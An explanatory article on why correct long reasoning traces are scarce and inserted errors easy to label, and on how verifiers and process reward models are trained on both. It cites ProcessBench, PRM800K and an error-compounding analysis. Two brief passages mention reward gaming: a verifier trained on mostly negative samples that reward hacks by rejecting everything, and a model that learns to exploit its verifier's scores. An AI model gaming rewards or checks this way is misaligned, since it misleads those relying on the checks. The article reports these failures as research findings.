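# Why correct long reasoning is hard for language models to produce and local errors are easy to insert, and how verifiers are trained on the difference

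## What are positive and negative reasoning samples, and what is claimed about them?

A reasoning trace is the written steps a language model takes from a problem to an answer. Traces are common in mathematics, logic and programming, where one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. Models still make such mistakes, so developers train other models, called verifiers, to judge whether a solution or a step is correct. Verifiers learn from positive samples, which are traces or single steps labeled "correct", and negative samples, which are labeled "incorrect".

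Positive samples seem harder to make than negative ones. A long solution can serve as a positive sample only if every step is correct and someone knows that it is. One can make a negative sample by changing a single step in a correct solution, and whoever changes it also knows where the error is. Many methods for training verifiers rely on this difference, although some researchers dispute that good negative samples are easy to make.

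### A worked example

One way to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 is to add the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5, then subtract the number of multiples of 15, which were counted twice. The table shows this solution next to a copy with one step altered.

| Step | Correct trace | Altered trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3. | There are 33 multiples of 3. |
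| 2 | There are 20 multiples of 5. | There are 20 multiples of 5. |
| 3 | There are 6 multiples of 15. | There are 7 multiples of 15. (first error) |
| 4 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 33 + 20 − 7 = 46 |

Step 3 of the altered trace is false because 7 × 15 is 105. This is an inserted error, one that somebody deliberately put into a correct trace. A natural error is one that a model makes while trying to solve the problem.

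Step 4 of the altered trace is harder to classify. Its arithmetic is right, but it starts from a false number and ends in a wrong answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 model-written solutions in which human experts marked the errors. It avoids this difficulty because the task is to find only the first error, the earliest step that does not follow from what comes before it. The experts counted miscalculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts as errors, as well as omissions such as a missing condition or justification.

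A more formal treatment labels each prefix, which is the problem together with all the steps so far. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a prefix as erroneous if it contains at least one logical error, so every longer prefix of the same trace is erroneous too. The position of the first error therefore determines all the labels. For a trace of T steps, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses this position, j, with j = T + 1 if there is no error. In the altered trace, only the last two of the four prefixes are erroneous, so j is 3. The correct trace also has four steps, so its j is 5.

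The size of a step is partly a matter of convention. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a step as typically one coherent piece of reasoning, such as a deduction or an intermediate conclusion. Some training methods instead treat the entire response, or each token (a word or word fragment), as one step.

### Verifiers, critics and reward models

Many verifiers return a number. A reward model is a model whose score developers use to rank outputs or train another model. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. On the altered trace, an ideal outcome reward model would return a low score, and an ideal process reward model would score steps 1 and 2 high and step 3 low. A critic is a verifier that explains in words what is wrong, for instance that only six multiples of 15 are below 100.

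Verifiers of this kind for word problems go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a 2021 OpenAI paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier on the labelled solutions. For each new problem, they had the model write 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest. This procedure, called best-of-N (here N = 100), improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger. The labels were easy to produce but imperfect, since some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

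In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label individual solution steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their training set, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. Supervision stopped at the first incorrect step of each solution. Best-of-N selection with the resulting process reward model solved 78.2% of a set of held-out problems, and it beat selection with an outcome reward model at every N tested. The two models' training sets differed in size and composition, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using a large process reward model in place of the human labellers, and step-level training did better there too.

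The negative samples in both projects were natural errors. In the 2021 work they were also on-policy, meaning they came from the same model whose solutions the verifier would later judge. Lightman and colleagues looked for hard negatives, which are difficult to tell from correct samples. They showed labellers wrong-answer solutions that the current process reward model rated highly, because obvious mistakes would have taught the model little.

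### Why a verifier needs both kinds of sample

Ke and colleagues describe the training of reward models for reasoning as binary classification, that is, sorting examples into two classes. Let p be the probability that the verifier gives to "correct", and let c be 1 for a positive sample and 0 for a negative one. The standard loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is then

−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)].

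With positive samples alone, c is always 1 and the loss is −log p. The verifier can reduce this loss to zero by always outputting p = 1, but it would then accept the altered trace as well as the correct one. With negative samples alone, the verifier would learn to reject everything.

The ratio of positive to negative samples also matters. In one experiment in *Critique to Verify* (2025), about 75% of the training samples were negative, and the verifier learned to reward hack, collecting reward without learning the intended task. On such data, a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is right three times out of four without examining the steps. An equal mix of positives and negatives solved the problem. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) gives the same reason for balancing its data, since a model may otherwise rely on how common each label is. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also trains its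 critic on an equal mix of correct and incorrect steps.

A single accuracy figure can hide this failure, so evaluators often report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. The verifier that always answers "incorrect" has a true negative rate of 100% and a true positive rate of zero. Zheng and colleagues use a stricter variant in which the verifier must also identify the erroneous step in a flawed solution. They report the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, which is zero if either accuracy is zero.

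### The claim in three parts

The claim that negative samples are easier to obtain than positive ones combines three claims, that they are easier to produce, easier to certify and easier to label. Any of these could be true without the others.

The production claim is that a correct trace is harder to produce than a flawed one. The counting solution is sound only if all four steps are right, while a change to any one of them can spoil it, and there are many ways to make that change. This is hard to dispute unless the flawed trace also has to be convincing. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls generating high-quality negative samples "fundamentally difficult". Di and colleagues argue that a model that reasons well tends towards the right answer, so asking it for both good reasoning and a wrong answer is unstable, and that a reward model easily detects crude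 breaks in the logic. They trained a separate model to write traces that look sound throughout but end in a wrong answer. "Seven multiples of 15" would not qualify, since one multiplication exposes the error. How easy negative samples are to make therefore depends a good deal on which kind a verifier needs.

The claim about certification is that showing a trace has no errors is harder than showing it has one. Lightman and colleagues point out that judging a solution without an answer key amounts to looking for its first mistake. That search can stop once it finds a bad step, but it has to cover the whole trace to establish that there are none.

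A wrong final answer shows that a trace contains an error, but a right one doesn't guarantee that every step is correct. If the correct answer is 47, someone who counts 34 multiples of 3 and 7 multiples of 15 still gets 34 + 20 − 7 = 47, because the two mistakes cancel. In the output of open models from 2024 and earlier, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. They dropped the solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find, which made up less than 1%.

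Other imperfect checks are also much more reliable when they reject a solution than when they accept one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that when a language model acted as its own verifier, the probability that a rejected solution was incorrect was close to 1. The probability that an accepted solution was incorrect remained substantial for all three types of verifier in the study.

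One result in *ProcessBench* seems to point the other way. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the solutions that ended up labelled correct, but on only 47.8% of those labelled erroneous. The annotators had reference solutions (solutions already accepted as correct, usually because people wrote or checked them), which may have made correct work easier to confirm. They also had to agree on which step went wrong first, which is harder than deciding whether a solution contains an error.

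An inserted error comes with a known label and location. Chen and colleagues list the difficulties of getting the same information by hand: annotators need expertise, their labels on one model's output may not suit the next model, and it is often unclear what makes a step "incorrect". Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) observe in *StructReward* that a naturally occurring wrong attempt may also contain several errors that interact. They therefore have a strong language model rewrite exactly one step of a trace that reached the right answer, leaving the others unchanged, and use the number of the rewritten step as the training label.

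Li and colleagues choose their original traces by final answer, but a trace can reach the right answer through mistakes that cancel out, as described above. If one of those mistakes comes before the rewritten step, the recorded location of the first error is wrong. The labelling claim therefore depends on knowing that the original solution is sound.

The alteration must also make the step wrong, because a different step may still be correct. For example, one could solve the counting problem by counting the 53 integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 and subtracting that count from 100. This solution departs from the reference solution at the first step but contains no mistake. A theoretical paper, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), handles this by assuming that each problem has only a small number of correct proofs and that the trainer can obtain them.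 Those proofs are the positive examples, and the negative examples come from the first step that departs from every correct proof. Under that assumption, the number of training problems sufficient to learn a good verifier grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. For most real problems, nobody has a list of every correct solution, so developers need another way to confirm that an inserted error is an error.

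### How this differs from "checking is easier than solving"

A better-known asymmetry is that solving a problem often takes more effort than checking a solution. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a long time but checking a completed grid is trivial. But Wei also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

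That comparison is between a solver and a checker, while the claims about samples compare a correct trace with a flawed one. One asymmetry can be large where the other is small. Checking the 900-digit sum takes almost as much work as computing it, yet anyone who has the right sum can change one digit to make a negative sample with an error at a known location. Checking a Sudoku grid is far easier than solving it, but confirming a correct grid takes only slightly more work than rejecting a faulty one.

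Checking involves more than one ability. *Variation in Verification* (2025) measured how often language models recognised correct solutions and how often they caught incorrect ones. The first rate depended mainly on the difficulty of the problem, and the second mainly on the capability of the model that wrote the solution.

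## Why is one error easier to make than a whole correct solution?

A long solution gives a model many chances to go wrong, and a single mistake can spoil it. If a solution has n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, the probability that all n steps are right is p^n. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would then write a flawless 100-step solution about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 95% per step, the probability of a flawless solution falls to about 36% after 20 steps (0.95^20).

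The two results are close because the model makes one error per solution on average in both cases (100 × 0.01 and 20 × 0.05). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the general rule. If ε is the probability of an error at each step, so that ε = 1 − p, then

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn),

where e is about 2.718. This follows from the fact that the natural logarithm of 1 − ε is never greater than −ε. The product εn is the expected number of errors. A model that averages one error per solution therefore writes a flawless one at most 37% of the time, and a model that averages three does so at most 5% of the time. To get 90% of 100-step solutions entirely right, a model could afford an error in only about one step in 950.

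Anyone with a correct trace can spoil it by changing one step, whether it has ten steps or a thousand. There are also many more wrong traces than correct ones. If each of 20 steps has one correct version and one wrong version, there are 1,048,576 possible traces, of which one is flawless and 20 contain exactly one error. Real problems usually have more than one correct solution, but the wrong ones still far outnumber them.

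### Where the calculation breaks down

The success rate per step, p, depends on how one divides a solution into steps. Cutting every step in half doubles n but doesn't change the solution, so p must rise, for example from 95% to about 97.5%. A trace is not more likely to fail just because it has more steps, and writing out smaller steps can make a model more accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D.

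The steps are not independent either. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025), which concerns questions that require several linked facts, uses a formula that does not need independence. It multiplies together each step's probability of being right given that all earlier steps were right. If that probability is the same value p at every step, p^n is still exact.

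Errors tend to cluster, but clustering of the kind measured in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes little difference to the chance of a flawless trace. The paper found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one. Only the 3.1% rate affects that chance, since a trace that reaches the higher rate already contains an error. If both rates held throughout, the average error rate would be about 3.3%. A prediction based on that average would be that 3.5% of 100-step traces are flawless, when the true figure would be 4.3%.

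Differences between problems can matter much more. Suppose a model never errs on the easier half of its problems and errs on 10% of steps in the harder half. Its average success rate per step is 95%. If every step succeeded independently at that rate, 36% of its 20-step solutions would be flawless. The true share is 56%, because the errors are concentrated in the harder half.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents, which act through software tools, on repairing failed requests to web services. Each task could stand alone or form part of a chain of up to 20. Multiplying the success rates on the separate tasks predicted that the models would complete 41.4% of the 20-task chains, but they completed 74.4%. Both figures leave out chains that no model completed. The models succeeded on 92.9% of single tasks, so length did lower success, but by much less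 than multiplication predicted.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a model that gets the early parts of a chain right tends to get the later parts right too. Second, the grading covered only the last task and the earlier results it depended on, so a model could skip some of the work that the prediction had counted. Every step in a step-labelled reasoning trace has to be right, so the 33-point gap probably overstates how far p^n is off for mathematics.

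The calculation also ignores that models sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. If a model that errs on 1% of steps repaired half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected error would rise from 37% to 61%. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases mark the start of a check, which may not have caught anything. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first step was wrong, its final answer was likely to be wrong too, though newer models may recover more often.

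Self-correction is less useful when every step of a positive sample must be correct. A model can make a mistake, retract it later, and still reach the right answer, but the wrong step remains in the trace.

### "Every step" and "some step"

A trace is correct only if every step follows from what comes before it, and a single step that does not follow makes it incorrect. Correctness is therefore a universal claim, which one counterexample refutes. In the altered counting solution, the fact that 7 × 15 is 105 proves that the trace contains an error, but proving that the original contains none requires checking every step.

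A reader who checks a trace in order, without knowing where its one error is, will find a randomly placed error about halfway through on average. Confirming a correct trace of the same length therefore takes only about twice as much work. The difference is much larger when someone points to the bad step, because the reader can then concentrate on that step however long the trace is. Anyone checking the label of an inserted error has this advantage, because the label identifies the step.

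Correct traces are even harder to certify when the checker makes mistakes. By the same p^n calculation, a checker that wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, will object to at least one step in 63% of sound 100-step traces. A second reader can settle an objection by looking closely at one step, but has to go through the whole trace again to rule out an error the checker missed.

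It can be hard to decide whether something is a flaw even after someone has located it. For example, two competent readers can agree that a proof skips a justification but disagree about whether it needed one.

### Editing compared with solving

Someone who inserts an error starts with a correct solution. They can spoil the solution to the counting problem by changing a 6 to a 7, without having to work out how to solve the problem or understand why the method works. Solving the problem requires noticing the double counting and knowing how to correct for it.

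The editor still needs to know that the new step is false, and the original solution makes this easy to check for simple factual steps. If the original correctly states that there are exactly 6 multiples of 15, an editor who changes the 6 to a 7 can confirm the error by comparing the two lines. Inferences take more care, because dropping a condition from a theorem, for instance, breaks a proof only if the argument relies on that condition.

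Correcting a flawed solution is harder than inserting an error. In the 20-step example above, an editor can create an error by changing any step of the correct trace, but to fix it, an editor has to find the one step that was changed and restore it. Many natural errors can't be fixed by changing a single step. For example, if the solver chose a method that cannot work, the editor has to think of another method.

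Editing also avoids the pull towards the right answer that Di and colleagues describe in models that reason well. Changing one step leaves the sound reasoning before it intact, and the new step only has to be plausible. Later steps may need rewriting too, because a final line that still subtracts 6 would reveal the change.

This comparison leaves out the work of first producing and checking the correct solution, but that only has to be done once. A 100-step solution has 100 places for an error, often with several possible errors at each, so it can yield hundreds of negative samples. A verifier would probably learn less from these than from the same number of unrelated solutions, because they all concern the same problem and share most of their text.

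### A theorem about generating and recognising valid text

The p^n calculation takes a model's error rate per step as given. Kalai and colleagues instead derive a lower limit on how often a model produces invalid text from how badly it distinguishes valid from invalid text. Their theorem concerns base models, which have been pretrained to imitate a large body of text but not trained further. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, restates the theorem.

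The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, of sizes |V| and |E|. A text x has probability P(x) in the training distribution, which contains no errors, and probability M(x) under the model. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

Kalai and colleagues then turn the language model into a classifier. It accepts a text if M(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. They consider a test in which half the examples are valid texts drawn from P and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. Call the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong err_IIV, where IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid". The theorem is that

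err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability M gives to the accepted texts and the total P gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because if the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would reduce its training loss. A more general version, for responses to prompts, replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

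To see how the bound works, suppose a model has no information about people's birthdays, has to name a date, and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. For each person there are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below the cut-off, so the classifier rejects them all and gets half of the test wrong. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

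The proof considers the texts above and below the cut-off separately:

- **Above the cut-off**, the classifier's mistakes are the errors that it accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|. It therefore adds more than twice as much to err as to err_IIV.
- **At or below the cut-off**, the mistakes are the valid texts that it rejects. Valid texts make up half of the test, so twice the share of these mistakes is the total probability that P gives to the rejected texts. The total that M gives to them is lower by at most δ. Part of M's total belongs to errors and counts towards err. The rest belongs to valid texts and comes to at most |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

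Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid text is harder than judging whether text is valid. They count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so their theorem covers long reasoning traces. A well-calibrated base model whose probabilities don't separate sound traces from random flawed ones must produce many flawed traces.

The theorem does not explain why longer solutions fail more often, because it does not include the number of steps, and its bound can be very weak for long traces. For example, a problem might have 100 steps, each with one correct version and nine wrong ones. A model that picks the correct version 99% of the time, and otherwise one of the nine at random, writes a flawed trace 63% of the time. But a flawed trace drawn uniformly at random is wrong at about 90 of its 100 steps, and the model gives it a far lower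 probability than the correct trace. The classifier therefore makes almost no mistakes, and the theorem's lower bound on the model's error rate is close to zero. Flawed traces are much harder for a verifier to detect when they differ from correct ones at a single step.

The bound also matters less after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system can avoid all errors by answering from a database and a calculator and otherwise replying "I don't know". Such a system is not calibrated in their sense, so δ is large. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can also make a model less calibrated, and developers train most reasoning models this way. The classifier in the theorem applies a cut-off to the model's own probabilities, so a model may have informative probabilities and still do badly when someone asks it to check a proof.

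### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking a solution is often easier than producing one. Wei observes that engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Preparation can make checking even easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and a good set of tests can check a program that would be tedious to read. This supports the claim that negative samples are easy to label, since a reference solution is also prepared in advance. An answer key helps less with positive samples because it checks only the final answer.

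Wei's counterexamples are more directly relevant to long reasoning. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. A person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but testing whether it benefits the general population would take years. The closest match is an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, since a reasoning trace is also a series of statements that each need checking. These cases weaken the general idea that checking is easy, but support the narrower claim that correct traces are hard to certify.

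How much checking helps also depends on the task and on which model does it. Lu and colleagues had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge solutions. They estimated how much a solver's accuracy would improve if it kept generating solutions until the verifier accepted one. The improvement was larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions of factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Models gained least from checking their own work. The more a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more likely the verifier was to accept wrong ones.

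A model has to learn to check solutions, even though checking may be easier in principle than solving, and learning to solve problems does not automatically teach it to check. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then tested them on judging another model's solutions. Training a 3-billion-parameter model to solve problems lowered its accuracy as a judge from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training it to judge raised it to 65.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved at judging by similar amounts under both kinds of training. Learning to judge also helped the models solve problems, and those trained only as judges solved about as many as those trained to solve.

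A more basic objection is that the intuition comes from a biased selection of problems. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the conjecture P ≠ NP implies that some of them are hard to solve. Because the conjecture covers only problems where checking is easy, it cannot show that checking is easier than solving in general.

Checking whether a program halts can be harder than writing one that does. Anyone can write a program that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. This is because a general checker has to handle any program it receives, including ones designed to mislead it, whereas the writer can choose an easy case.

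One reply is that the checker can be selective too. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that does not obviously halt and ask for another. This works less well against an adversary, who would look for a program that seems obviously to halt but does not. Similarly, in software security, a reviewer has to examine all of the software to rule out a weakness that an attacker could have hidden in one place. Writing secure software can therefore be easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure.

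But the asymmetry helps the reviewer here, because finding one flawed step is enough. Someone who claims to have found a weakness can often prove it by carrying out the attack. A reviewer who catches only some of the problems may also be useful enough in practice. Pointing out flaws does not always lead to the right conclusion, though. Jurors, for example, hear each side attack the other's case and can still reach the wrong verdict.

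Another reply is that when a problem has a single answer, checking an answer need not be much harder than finding it, because anyone who can solve the problem can compare their own answer with the proposed one. This argument does not apply to the steps of a trace, which may use a method the checker has never seen.

These arguments barely weaken the claim that inserted errors are easy to label, because an honest editor reports where it made the change. They matter more for positive samples, where the checker has to establish that every step holds. A trainer can discard any trace that is hard to check, but the remaining positive samples will then tend to be short or easy to follow. The adversarial case arises once the verifier is in use, if its scores serve as rewards for another model. That model may learn to write whatever the verifier accepts, including errors unlike any that an editor inserted.

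## Why are correct long solutions scarce, and how are they obtained?

The easiest way to collect positive samples is to have a model write many solutions to problems with known answers, then keep the ones that end in the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their training data this way. But a correct final answer is weak evidence that a long argument is correct. Developers who need every step to be right have to use other methods, which take more work or have other weaknesses.

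### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A faulty argument can also reach the correct answer to the earlier counting problem. Of the integers from 1 to 15, seven are divisible by 3 or 5, and the pattern repeats in every later block of 15. Seven fifteenths of 100 is about 46.7, which rounds to 47.

The arithmetic and the answer are right, but the rounding is unjustified. The multiples are not spread evenly within each block, so rounding to the nearest whole number does not always give the true count. For the integers from 1 to 98, the same argument gives 46, but the true count is 45. A program that compares final answers would still label the solution for 1 to 100 as positive.

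In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues found such solutions at every level of difficulty. The table adds the two middle problem sets to the figures given earlier.

| Problem set | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a flawed step | Average steps in flawless solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 5.1 |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 6.0 |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 500 | 161 (32.2%) | 8.7 |
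| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 500 | 259 (51.8%) | 7.4 |

Longer solutions explain only part of the increase. Solutions to Omni-MATH problems were slightly shorter on average than solutions to OlympiadBench problems, but they contained flawed steps much more often. Every model that wrote solutions produced flawed steps more often on harder problems. The shares of solutions with flawed steps are somewhat uncertain, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which too few annotators agreed.

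A short calculation shows why difficulty matters so much. Let s be the share of a model's solutions that have sound reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. Among solutions with right answers, the share with sound reasoning is then

sα / (sα + (1 − s)β).

Suppose sound solutions reach the right answer 95% of the time (α) and flawed ones 10% of the time (β). If half of the model's solutions are sound, about 90% of those with right answers are sound. If only 5% are sound, as might happen on a hard problem, only about 33% of those with right answers are sound. This share falls because more of the solutions are flawed, even though β stays the same. β is higher for yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right about half the time.

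Estimates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define flaws differently. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators counted a missing essential step as a flaw but could ignore small errors that did not affect the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues counted any false claim as a flaw, even if the answer did not depend on it, but did not count a plausible claim as false just because its justification was incomplete.

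Very few solutions to hard problems pass a strict standard. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among solutions with the right final answer, 12.5% of those from OpenAI's o1 were correct throughout, and none of those from DeepSeek R1 were.

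Newer models do better but still make such errors. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. That count depends partly on close decisions, because physicists and a panel of AI models labelled the solutions separately and agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of cases. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24.

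A similar gap appears in code. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), five models decided whether two programs always behave the same way. They were right on 906 of 1,000 tasks, but a checker accepted only 564 of the proofs they wrote. The best model had 188 of its 200 proofs accepted and the worst had 80. A model whose proof was rejected did not necessarily guess, since writing a complete proof takes more skill than reaching a decision. But a developer who needs proofs as positive samples would get far fewer than the 90.6% accuracy suggests.

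### What flawed positives do to a verifier

*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) tested whether these false positives harm a verifier. Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered 59% of the questions in StrategyQA correctly, which is not much better than guessing, since they are yes-or-no questions. Each question requires several facts. GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of the solutions with right answers, and its judgments agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on 100 examples.

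They then trained verifiers on three data sets of the same size. The negative samples were always solutions with wrong answers, but the positive samples differed:

- **Low quality:** solutions with wrong answers, in which the researchers had replaced the final answer with the right one.
- **Baseline:** solutions with right answers, whatever their reasoning.
- **High quality:** solutions with right answers whose reasoning GPT-4 had approved.

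Each verifier had to choose among five solutions to a question. One was sound, two reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, and two had wrong answers. The verifier trained on low-quality positives chose the sound solution about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The one trained on high-quality positives did significantly better than the baseline.

Kawabata and Sugawara also replaced the baseline positives with high-quality ones in steps of 10%. The verifier chose the sound solution increasingly often, but it chose a right answer about as often as before. A developer who measured only answer accuracy would therefore miss the harm that flawed positives do.

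Flawed positives may matter less when the aim is to train a model to solve problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, analyse training in which a model writes a group of solutions to each problem and receives a reward for each right answer. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With s, α and β as above, and σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage (how far a solution's reward is above the group average, divided by σ) approaches

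- (1 − s)(α − β)/σ for solutions with sound reasoning, and
- −s(α − β)/σ for solutions with flawed reasoning,

as the group gets larger. If sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, so that α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning on average. This is true even in the example where two thirds of the solutions with right answers are flawed. Most flawed solutions to that problem have wrong answers and earn nothing.

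Wen and colleagues tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a smaller model to judge the reasoning. After training, the model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both a right answer and correct reasoning, for any number of attempts up to 1,024. But the theorem describes only averages, so it does not show that any particular solution is sound, as a positive sample must be.

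### Correct answers marked wrong

Answer checkers also reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small DeepSeek model write four answers to each of over 250,000 problems. A widely used rule-based program, Prime Verifier, then compared them with the answer key. Two language models re-examined about 226,000 responses that the program had rejected, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and agreed with the models on all but one.

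Correct answers were most often rejected because the model's answer or the answer key contained ordinary language. Differences in formatting and notation were also common causes, such as a range written as an interval in one and as an inequality in the other. These errors waste positive samples and, if a developer uses the rejected responses as negative samples, give many of them the wrong label.

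These false rejections also slow down reinforcement learning, because the model learns nothing from a problem when every response to it gets the same reward. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong on about 50% of problems, while the language models did so on only 35%. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to catch false rejections, and its use in training raised pass rates by up to 10% on some tests. Their figures cover only final answers, so some of the 87,000 recovered responses may still contain flawed reasoning.

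The answer key can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

### How often do models write complete proofs?

Many advanced problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, scored 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the doctoral ones. On average, scores were 17 points lower on the doctoral problems.

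These scores understate how well models handle ordinary coursework, because Kong and colleagues removed problems that models seemed to solve consistently. The scores also depend heavily on how the test was built. In an earlier version of *AdvancedMathBench* with 296 problems, the same model scored 75.8 and 66.1. Grading was automatic, and on 94 expert-labelled proofs the grader accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones.

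Many of the failures went beyond an error in one step. Of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, 41 were based on a misreading of the problem or were aimed at the wrong statement, while 26 contained faulty reasoning, such as a false claim or an unjustified leap. For a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, faulty reasoning was the most common cause, accounting for 81 of 177 failed proofs. The p^n calculation treats each step as a separate chance of error, so it fits the weaker model's failures better than GPT-5.5's.

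Kong and colleagues also asked models to judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had labelled. When they credited a model for rejecting an invalid proof only if its reasons were right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest true negative rate, at 55.8%. Some models accepted nearly every proof. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a true positive rate of 95.3% but a true negative rate of 32.0%. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. In nearly all of those 95 cases, it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error.

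If rejecting an invalid proof counts as correct whatever the verifier's reason, the highest true negative rate rises to 73.8%. A developer who only needs to filter out flawed proofs may care more about this figure, but even at this rate the verifier accepts more than a quarter of the invalid proofs.

By autumn 2026, newer models were much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) contains 100 problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Models must prove them in Lean, a language in which a program checks every inference. As of October 29, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a specialised system called AlephProver had each proved all 100. The average cost per problem ranged from $0.56 to $9.35.

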